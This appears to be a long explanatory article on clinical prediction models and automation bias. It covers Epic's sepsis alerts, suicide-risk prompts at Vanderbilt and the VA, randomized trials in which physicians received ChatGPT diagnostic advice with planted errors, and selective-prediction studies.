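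The Epic model also uses vital signs and other measurements, so its alerts don't depend only on the doctor's orders. To separate the two, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no orders. When they left out scores from after the first sign of suspicion, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The orders probably account for some of the decline, and the rest may reflect how little information the record holds early in a hospital stay.

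In an emergency department study described in Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022), doctors also tended to order antibiotics before the score reached 6. Among 21 patients with confirmed sepsis, the order came a median of five minutes earlier.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first.

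The researchers evaluated the second version in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The second version also passed the test that the first had failed at Michigan, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system.

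Most alerts were still false. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. At three minutes per check, that would take one to two hours. This many alerts makes alert fatigue likely, where staff who have seen too many false alerts start to dismiss them all, including correct ones.

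Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on the method of counting. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals where the second version ran without showing its scores to staff. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, it had an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Using the highest score favours any model that produces many scores per patient, while judging each prediction is closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences. These hospitals had not adjusted the model to their patients, which may partly explain why it did worse there than at the other four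 health systems.

To reduce repeat alerts, Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, although they note that this cannot make alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alert can suppress a correct one later. A doctor who dismisses an alert in the morning may therefore not get another when the patient deteriorates at noon.

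Neither study can show whether the model finds cases that clinicians would never have recognised. Both counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered antibiotics and a culture, so an alert for a patient with untreated sepsis counted as a false alarm. The definition can also date sepsis later than a doctor would. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the definition. An alert two hours before a patient meets the definition may therefore come five hours after many doctors would have started treatment.

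A recent meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, is less favourable than the 2026 validation, with an average AUC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a good reason not to apply the 0.65 to the second version, but the figure is still relevant to hospitals that use the first.

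### Whether alerts help patients

The 2026 validation did not examine whether the second version saves lives. The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomized study of the first version. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients whose clinicians could see the model's warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care.

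This seems inconsistent with the emergency department study in which the model made no difference to the time to antibiotics. The results may differ because MetroHealth's alerts also went to a pharmacist. In the other study, the doctor had typically ordered antibiotics before the score reached 6, but patients received them a median of 38.5 minutes after it did. A pharmacist who gets an alert could shorten that wait. An alert can therefore help a patient even when the doctor learns nothing new from it, if it prompts a colleague to act sooner.

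Results from other systems also suggest that the response matters as much as the score. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes a different Epic score, the Deterioration Index, which 11 hospitals connected directly to their rapid response teams. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the teams were called during 37.5% of these patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3%. The report doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the score, the extra visits or other changes in care.

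In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a competing sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats the university's claim that the tool has reduced deaths by nearly 20%. That figure comes from the tool's developer, and it is not evidence about Epic's model.

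### What to know at the bedside

Clinicians cannot validate a model during a shift, but they should know how it performs in their own hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. In the 2026 validation, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a patient with a score of 25 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Epic provides a tool for checking the model on a hospital's own patients, and the hospital should give its staff the results in a form they can use, such as "about one in five of our alerts is right".

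The results should also cover different kinds of patient. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, among patients without sepsis, the model flagged about a third of those over 69 but under 1% of those younger than 34. It also missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the younger group. If a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old have the same initial risk, an alert therefore deserves more attention for the 25-year-old, and the absence of an alert is less reassuring for that patient.

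A doctor also needs to know what the model uses as predictors and when the alert appeared. An alert that came before anyone had ordered tests or treatment may be new evidence. But if the model uses antibiotics as a predictor and the alert came ten minutes after the doctor ordered them, the doctor should give it little weight as confirmation. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version still uses medications and procedures, so the timing of its alerts matters even though it performed well before clinicians had placed their orders.

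There may be no alert because the score is low, because someone muted the alert, or because the model does not yet have the data it needs. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand.

A high negative predictive value can be falsely reassuring when a condition is rare, as with Epic's separate sepsis model for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits, 189 of them with sepsis. Only about 11 in 10,000 of these children had sepsis, so clinicians could be nearly certain that a child did not have it before looking at the model. Among children without an alert, the figure was still about 7 in 10,000. The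 negative predictive value of 99%, which the article takes to mean that clinicians can be nearly certain a child without an alert does not have sepsis, therefore mostly reflects how rare sepsis was. Epic objects that the study used different criteria for sepsis than the model does, and points to a hospital where children with sepsis received fluids faster after the model was introduced. Neither point makes the absence of an alert a good reason to stop worrying about a child who looks ill.

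### Practising with unreliable alerts

Hospitals could let clinicians rehearse these situations in simulation, where a mistake harms nobody. A trainee might work through a shift of simulated patients with a realistic mix of true and false alerts. In one case, the alert would appear just after the trainee ordered antibiotics. In another, a patient would deteriorate while an earlier dismissal kept the alert muted. The instructors could also degrade the model partway through, for instance by cutting off its laboratory results so that scores stayed low in patients who were getting worse. (Whether clinicians notice such a decline unprompted is a separate question.)

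The exercise would need enough correct alerts, including some for patients who do not look ill. Otherwise trainees could do well by dismissing every alert, and would take that habit back to the ward. For the same reason, instructors should mark the reasoning as well as the result. A trainee who examines a flagged patient, finds another explanation for the fever and arranges to recheck in an hour has responded well, even if the patient later turns out to have sepsis.

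## Suicide-risk prompts that clinicians could ignore

Clinicians may never use a prediction if the prompt that shows it is easy to overlook. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville compared an intrusive prompt with an unobtrusive one, using a model called VSAIL that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. VSAIL uses diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details from the health record, so nobody has to question the patient first. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021), Walsh, Johnson and colleagues tested it on 77,973 patients. It performed well outside psychiatry, though not equally well everywhere, and they advised recalibrating it before using it in a new setting.

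### A pop-up or a line in the record

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) ran the trial in three neurology clinics (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*). Most people who die by suicide have seen a health care provider in the previous year, according to VUMC News' *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025). Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but neurology clinics don't routinely ask every patient about it.

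The software calculated each patient's risk at check-in. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the estimate reached the 2% threshold at 596 of 7,732 visits. The researchers took this threshold from their earlier validation, in which everyone above it was in the model's highest-risk group.

The software then randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts. At 289 visits, a window opened on the clinician's screen and prompted an assessment of suicide risk. At the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel that summarizes the patient's record, and the clinician had to hover over them to see the same window. The same clinician could therefore get the pop-up for one patient and only the panel text for the next.

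| | Pop-up | Passive display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The 42% is based on decisions that clinicians entered in the prompt. For 58 of those 121 visits, the notes contain no assessment. Some clinicians may have done the assessment without recording it, and others may have entered a decision without following through. The paper describes the pop-up as producing "18-fold higher rates", but 18 is the odds ratio. The rate was about 11 times as high.

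A year earlier, before either prompt existed, clinicians in the same clinics recorded an assessment in their notes at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risks. The lower rate with the passive display may be due to other differences between the two years, but there is no sign that the display helped.

### What the interruption changed

Clinicians could decline either prompt. The pop-up made the model's output hard to miss, but they still declined it at 168 of 289 visits. Walsh and colleagues cite research in which clinicians preferred passive displays but admitted that they might not see or use them. If a hospital follows this preference, hardly any of its clinicians may use the model.

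Interruptions take attention, and the trial tested them under favourable conditions. The 71 clinicians saw an average of about four pop-ups each in six months. They might not respond as well to four a day, when alert fatigue could set in. The model did limit the prompts to 8% of visits.

The trial also doesn't show whether the 168 refusals were justified. A neurologist might have known that the patient's psychiatrist had asked about suicide the day before, or might have been running late. Clinicians left only 40 comments, and in four of them they called the alert inappropriate for the patient.

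The trial also could not show whether the prompts prevented suicide attempts. The researchers had not designed it to detect such an effect, and they found no record of an attempt within 30 days in either group. Screening was rare in the passive group, so it cannot explain why that group had no recorded attempts.

The absence of attempts also casts doubt on the model's calibration. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide within 30 days. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a count of zero. Vanderbilt's records may have missed attempts, or the model may overestimate risk in these clinics. The model could still rank patients usefully, but a neurologist would have no good basis for telling a patient "you have a 3% chance of attempting suicide this month".

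### A flag that staff have to answer

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) requires clinicians to respond to its suicide-risk flags. Its REACH VET programme, which began in 2017, uses a model to rank patients by suicide risk each month and flags the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who must review the veteran's care, try to make contact and document both. The clinician still decides what care to offer.

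Clinicians' compliance improved over time. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and 86% in December 2018. By October 2020, according to *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, they had contacted 98% and reviewed their care. Compliance also depends on staffing. Some suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025) that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who did not respond.

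The benefit is hard to measure because veterans tend to enter the top 0.1% when they are doing badly, so many would improve without the programme. McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared these veterans with those just below the cut-off, and both groups with similar veterans from before the programme. The table shows how the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before they entered the group to the six months after.

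| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the programme | -7 points | -3 points | -4 points |
| During the programme | -10 points | -4 points | -6 points |

Suicide attempts fell by 10 percentage points among flagged veterans, but in the comparison the programme accounted for only two of those points. Adjusting for age and sex raises the estimate to five points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Flagged veterans also had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan, a document setting out how a person can help prevent their own suicide. The VA evaluated its own programme, without randomization.

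The programme has not been shown to affect deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, found no association between the programme and suicide after 6, 12 or 24 months. At 24 months, the estimated suicide risk was 8% lower with the programme, but the uncertainty interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may still prevent some suicides.

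### Whom the veterans' model misses

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* puts the model's positive predictive value for suicide at 0.05%, or one death for every 2,000 flagged patients. That would be far too low to justify hospitalizing someone against their will, but it may be high enough to justify a phone call and a review of care, especially because flagged veterans also have a higher risk of suicide attempts and other harms.

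The same study found that the model did not flag 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide. Any model that flags only one patient in a thousand will miss most of these deaths, so a clinician should not be reassured when a patient isn't flagged. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that focusing on recently hospitalized veterans would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide for the same money and effort.

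Critics also objected to the model's choice of predictors. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) recounts a 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, which found that the model gave extra weight to "divorced and male" and "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. A VA official told The Fuller Project that a history of sexual assault was not among the strongest predictors. This can be a fair statistical reason for leaving a variable out, but a clinician who doesn't know about the omission may assume that the score already accounts for a patient's assault.

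In June 2025 the VA introduced a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, which adds military sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes 650 predictors and data from more than seven million veterans, and reports better identification of cases and equitable performance across demographic groups. The studies of suicide attempts and deaths covered the first version, so they cannot show whether the revision helps patients more.

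The new model can use sexual trauma only if it is in the record. One in three women veterans has told a VA provider about such trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest the true share may be more than two in three. A woman who first mentions an assault during the outreach call therefore gives the clinician information the model lacked.

### Asking about suicide

A patient who sees a neurologist about a tremor probably doesn't expect a question about suicide. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, interviewed 62 patients at three health systems. Those already in mental health care or case management expected such questions and mostly appreciated them, particularly when the clinician was comfortable with the subject. A neurologist may need to introduce the question, for example by saying, "Living with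 this illness can be hard, and I ask about that as well as the tremor. Have you had any thoughts of killing yourself?"

Two-thirds of the patients reacted positively to the idea of suicide-risk models, but many had worries. Thirteen feared that raising the subject could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen, almost all of them different patients, feared coercive treatment or legal consequences, some because they had been hospitalized involuntarily or visited by police. One said their first thought would be "what are you going to do to me?" A clinician can explain what usually happens after a patient says yes to a question about suicidal thoughts, without promising that the patient won't be hospitalized.

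Many patients asked about suicidal thoughts will say no. According to *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, the usual process may end with that answer. But McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides in VA data occurred among patients who had screened negative on a standard question about suicidal thoughts. A denial is still not a warning sign, since most patients who are not at risk also screen negative.

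In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 flagged patients will attempt suicide in the next month. When a clinician asks about suicidal thoughts, 15 of those 30 deny having them, as do 873 of the other 970. Of the 888 patients who deny suicidal thoughts, 15 will make an attempt, so a denial should lower the estimated risk from 3% to 1.7%.

The clinician therefore has good reason to believe a patient who denies suicidal thoughts, but also some reason to keep talking. At Kaiser Permanente Washington, one of the three health systems, a pilot encouraged clinicians to assess flagged patients more fully even if they had denied such thoughts on a questionnaire. The clinician might ask about sleep, recent losses and earlier attempts, then explain how to get help if things change. "The computer says you're at high risk" is a poor reply to a denial, because it uses a group estimate as evidence that this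 patient is lying. It may also confirm the fears of a patient who denied suicidal thoughts to avoid being hospitalized.

### Whether to mention the model

Clinicians in the two pilots that Yarborough and colleagues studied did not tell patients about the model. Most patients did not know it had flagged them, so the interviews could not show how they would have felt about being told. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 102 psychiatric inpatients read hypothetical conversations introducing such a programme, and few reacted badly. That is encouraging, but patients may react worse to a real call.

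The VA intends its clinicians to be more open, but in practice they may not be. At one VA facility, only 7% of clinicians told flagged veterans that they had been identified as at high risk. Matthew Miller, who directs the department's suicide prevention work, told Government Executive that the calls are unscripted. In an example he gave, the caller begins by telling the veteran "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide", then offers resources and asks for the veteran's views. The offer is good, but the opening could sound like a diagnosis. A gentler version would be: "We regularly review records to find people who might benefit from extra support. The review looks at suicide risk, among other things, and it can be wrong about any one person. How have you been doing?"

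Someone who gets an unexpected call deserves to know what prompted it. During an appointment, the clinician can ask about suicide as part of ordinary care without first mentioning the model. But if the patient asks why, an honest answer includes the flag. Hiding it would risk the trust the conversation depends on, and a patient who knows about the flag can correct a mistake in the record.

Explaining why the model flagged someone takes more care. MDedge reports that a diagnosis of arthritis or diabetes counts toward a veteran's risk score in the VA model. A veteran who hears this might wrongly conclude that his diabetes is making him suicidal. The clinician could say that the review combines many details, none of which is decisive alone, and then ask what has been difficult lately.

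## Wrong advice given to physicians trained in AI

Training is the usual answer to automation bias, because clinicians who understand how AI systems fail should be able to catch the failures. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run three randomized trials with physicians who had already had such training. The physicians worked through written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, which is a large language model and not a prediction model. The trials are still useful here because in two of them the researchers chose which advice would be wrong, which would be unethical on a ward.

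### What the model added

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, enrolled 60 physicians between December 2024 and May 2025, and 58 finished. According to LUMS, all of them had completed 20 hours of training, including how to recognise AI errors. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Graders marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

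Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted gain was 27.5 percentage points (95% uncertainty interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But departing from its advice was sometimes right, because physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed.

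The Lahore trial can't show how much the training contributed to the gain, because every physician in it was trained. GPT-4 barely helped the 50 American physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, but training may not explain the difference, because the Lahore physicians had more room to improve. They scored 43% without a language model, while the Americans scored 74% on a different set of cases.

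### Three planted errors

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to judge six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them.

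Half the physicians were offered GPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered. The other half were offered versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

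| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | -14.0 points (-19.7 to -8.3) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | -18.3 points (-26.6 to -10.0) |

The unadjusted difference between the reasoning scores is 11.6 points. The adjusted figure of 14 comes from a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily be stronger by chance. If the physicians who received the errors would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others given the same advice, but instead scored 11.6 points lower, then the errors lowered their scores by 14 points. The adjustment widened the gap, which implies that the group with the errors had some advantage of this kind.

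The 14-point average loss understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was about 28 points, and the loss in accuracy of the leading diagnosis was about 37 points. The losses were probably larger among physicians who consulted ChatGPT, since those who didn't read its recommendations couldn't be misled by them.

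Under the scoring in MedPath's entry, the best leading diagnosis earns 18 points and a reasonable alternative earns 9, but each supporting finding or next step earns at most one. A physician who accepted ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis would therefore lose most of the points for that case, even after listing the patient's findings correctly. The lower scores show that physicians reached worse conclusions, but the rest of their reasoning may have been sound.

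The results also don't show that the training failed. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group, so its results can't be used to estimate the training's effect. Researchers would have to randomize the training itself, then give trained and untrained physicians both correct and wrong advice. If wrong advice lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points and trained physicians' scores by 14, the training would have prevented a loss of 11 points. If both groups' scores fell by 14, it would have prevented none of the loss. Researchers would also need to compare scores with correct advice, because training could make physicians suspicious enough to reject good recommendations along with bad ones. None of the Lahore trials has this design, so the 20 hours of training may have helped a great deal or not at all.

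### The same mistake from a colleague

*Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* (Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, 2026) objects that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A physician misled by ChatGPT might have made the same mistake if a consultant had given the same advice. If so, the second Lahore trial measured how physicians respond to bad advice in general, and most of what it found should not be called "automation bias".

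The trial cannot test this objection because all the advice came from ChatGPT. A test would require a control group that receives the same wrong recommendations, word for word, presented as a human colleague's opinion. Any extra points physicians lost when they believed the advice came from ChatGPT would be due to automation bias, while equal losses in both groups would mean that the source makes no difference.

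*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a similar comparison that Gaube and colleagues ran in 2021. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. This is good evidence for the objection, although advice written by a person may not persuade in the way a language model's answer does. However, another study found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for identical error rates.

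A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if the mistake came from a consultant. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because if the source of the advice makes no difference, practice in checking any advice against the patient's findings should help more than lessons on how language models work. But a model's mistakes can spread further. A flawed model can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it, while a consultant's error reaches the few colleagues who ask.

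The trial also had no group that worked without advice. Physicians given flawed recommendations may have scored lower than those given unaltered ones because the errors harmed them or because they lacked good advice in three cases. In the first trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points, close to the estimated loss of 28 points in the flawed cases, so wrong advice may have left physicians roughly where they would have been with none. The comparison is rough because physicians with unaltered advice scored 71.4% in the first trial and 84.9% in the second, which suggests that the cases or the participants differed.

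*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) shows a simple way to fill this gap. Each physician judged four to six difficult cases, and the software hid the AI's advice in one random case. In those cases, physicians chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. Without that figure, a reader might blame the advice for many mistakes that physicians would have made anyway.

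### A traffic light beside the answer

The third trial tested a "nudge", a change in how people receive information that leaves them free to choose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted it as a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in June 2026. All 72 physicians had AI training. They judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

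One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, included so that physicians would have realistic expectations. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated it by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

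Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The nudge probably helped, but the true benefit could be slight or nearly as large as the loss in the second trial. The average combines cases with sound and flawed recommendations, so it may include both points gained by rejecting an error after a red light and points lost by doubting a correct answer after an amber one. Since the cues always appeared together, the trial cannot separate their effects. The case-specific rating seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure is the same for a good recommendation and a bad one. Tundra Space, which reproduces the registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 50, and the final paper should explain why the trial grew.

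More importantly, the traffic light may not work as well on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers had introduced the errors in the wrong recommendations, so three other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. When a language model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could stay green. The colour is also automated advice, and a physician who trusts it may stop checking the recommendation itself.

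*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered questions more accurately with a language model (82.6%) than without one (70.8%). Some of the model's answers carried a supporting citation, and physicians were more likely to follow those answers whether they were right or wrong. Physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a citation and 34% when it did not. Those who had been right on their own resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% when it did not.

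*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research that helps explain when such additions work. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the answer less effort than accepting it blindly. A quotation from the patient's chart that contradicts the diagnosis would do this. A reference to a long guideline probably would not, because few physicians have time to open it.

### From a diagnosis to a probability

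Two findings from Lahore probably apply to prediction models as well. Being free to ignore the advice did not protect physicians from its errors, and general training in AI did not ensure that they caught mistakes the researchers thought a trained doctor should be able to spot.

A wrong probability may be even harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis. If ChatGPT suggests a disease that usually causes fever, a physician can question it when the patient has none. But when a model estimates a patient's risk at 12% and it should be 30%, the chart may contain nothing that contradicts the estimate. To suspect a mistake, the clinician needs to know which predictors the model uses and how well it performs on local patients, as with a sepsis alert. A course on writing prompts and evaluating text would not teach this.

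Other differences could make prediction models less misleading. A bare number may be less persuasive than a fluent paragraph, and it leaves the clinician to work out the diagnosis. Clinicians who receive many false alerts may also come to rely on the model too little. This was less of a danger for the Lahore physicians, who had only six recommendations to consider. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarizes an argument by Rodman and Zwaan that language models behave more like "cognitive partners than fixed calculators". A prediction model is much closer to a calculator, since a new symptom can change its output only if that symptom is one of its predictors.

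AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment in which systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. An accompanying editorial warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice.

### When the model withholds its prediction

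If clinicians cannot reliably reject wrong predictions, software could try to withhold them. In selective prediction, a model abstains when its output seems likely to mislead, usually because its uncertainty is high, and the clinician decides alone. Developers have mostly evaluated this approach with simulations, which assume that clinicians who see no prediction decide as they would without a model.

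*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The cases were based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them. Each condition needs its own treatment. A prediction model scored each condition from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning that the patient probably had it.

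Each clinician first judged three cases without the model and then six with it. One group saw all the predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold a prediction.

| | No model | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
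| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The first column supplies the comparison missing from the Lahore trial. Clinicians did worse with wrong predictions than with no model, so here the wrong advice did actual harm. (The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness might account for a little of the difference.)

Hiding the wrong predictions almost eliminated the extra needless treatment, but clinicians still missed more of the conditions that needed treating. They would miss 42 of every 100 when the model's prediction was hidden, compared with 31 without the model. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. Leaving pneumonia untreated is usually a worse mistake than giving a needless course of antibiotics.

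The software in this study was also far better at abstaining than a real system could be. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A deployed model would have to abstain based on something like its own uncertainty, and some confident mistakes would get through. Better error detection would not solve the problem of missed conditions, since these came from how clinicians responded when the software withheld a prediction.

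Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Suppose a breathless patient has a score of 80 for heart failure and the deferral message for pneumonia. The clinician prescribes a diuretic, feels that the case makes sense and doesn't reconsider pneumonia. Hospitals could test a more explicit message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed. Please decide whether to treat it."

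Clinicians can also wrongly take the absence of a prompt as reassurance when a system has missed something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

### How far experience protects

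In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

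Training level also appeared to protect against wrong advice among the 20 residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-cancer risk assessment. The advice was an estimate of risk, so the task was close to using a prediction model. The odds ratio for training level was 0.09, a very strong effect, but its true size is uncertain with so few residents. The cases were written descriptions, so the study did not test whether residents could use their own reading of an image to correct a wrong estimate.

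Less experienced clinicians may also gain the most from correct advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found decision support especially promising for them. Across all participants, however, accuracy was 62.5% when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it was wrong, and participants' confidence did not track whether the tool was right. A hospital that offers a tool mainly to junior staff may therefore be giving it to the people it can both help and mislead the most.

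In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed to do better when the model withheld its prediction. In those cases, the share of conditions left untreated rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool, but by only 2 among the 78 who had. This may be because people who have worked with these systems know better what an abstention means, which a course might be able to teach. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

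Experienced clinicians may lose skill if they stop practising without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients might explain some or all of the fall.

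## Noticing that a model has become unreliable

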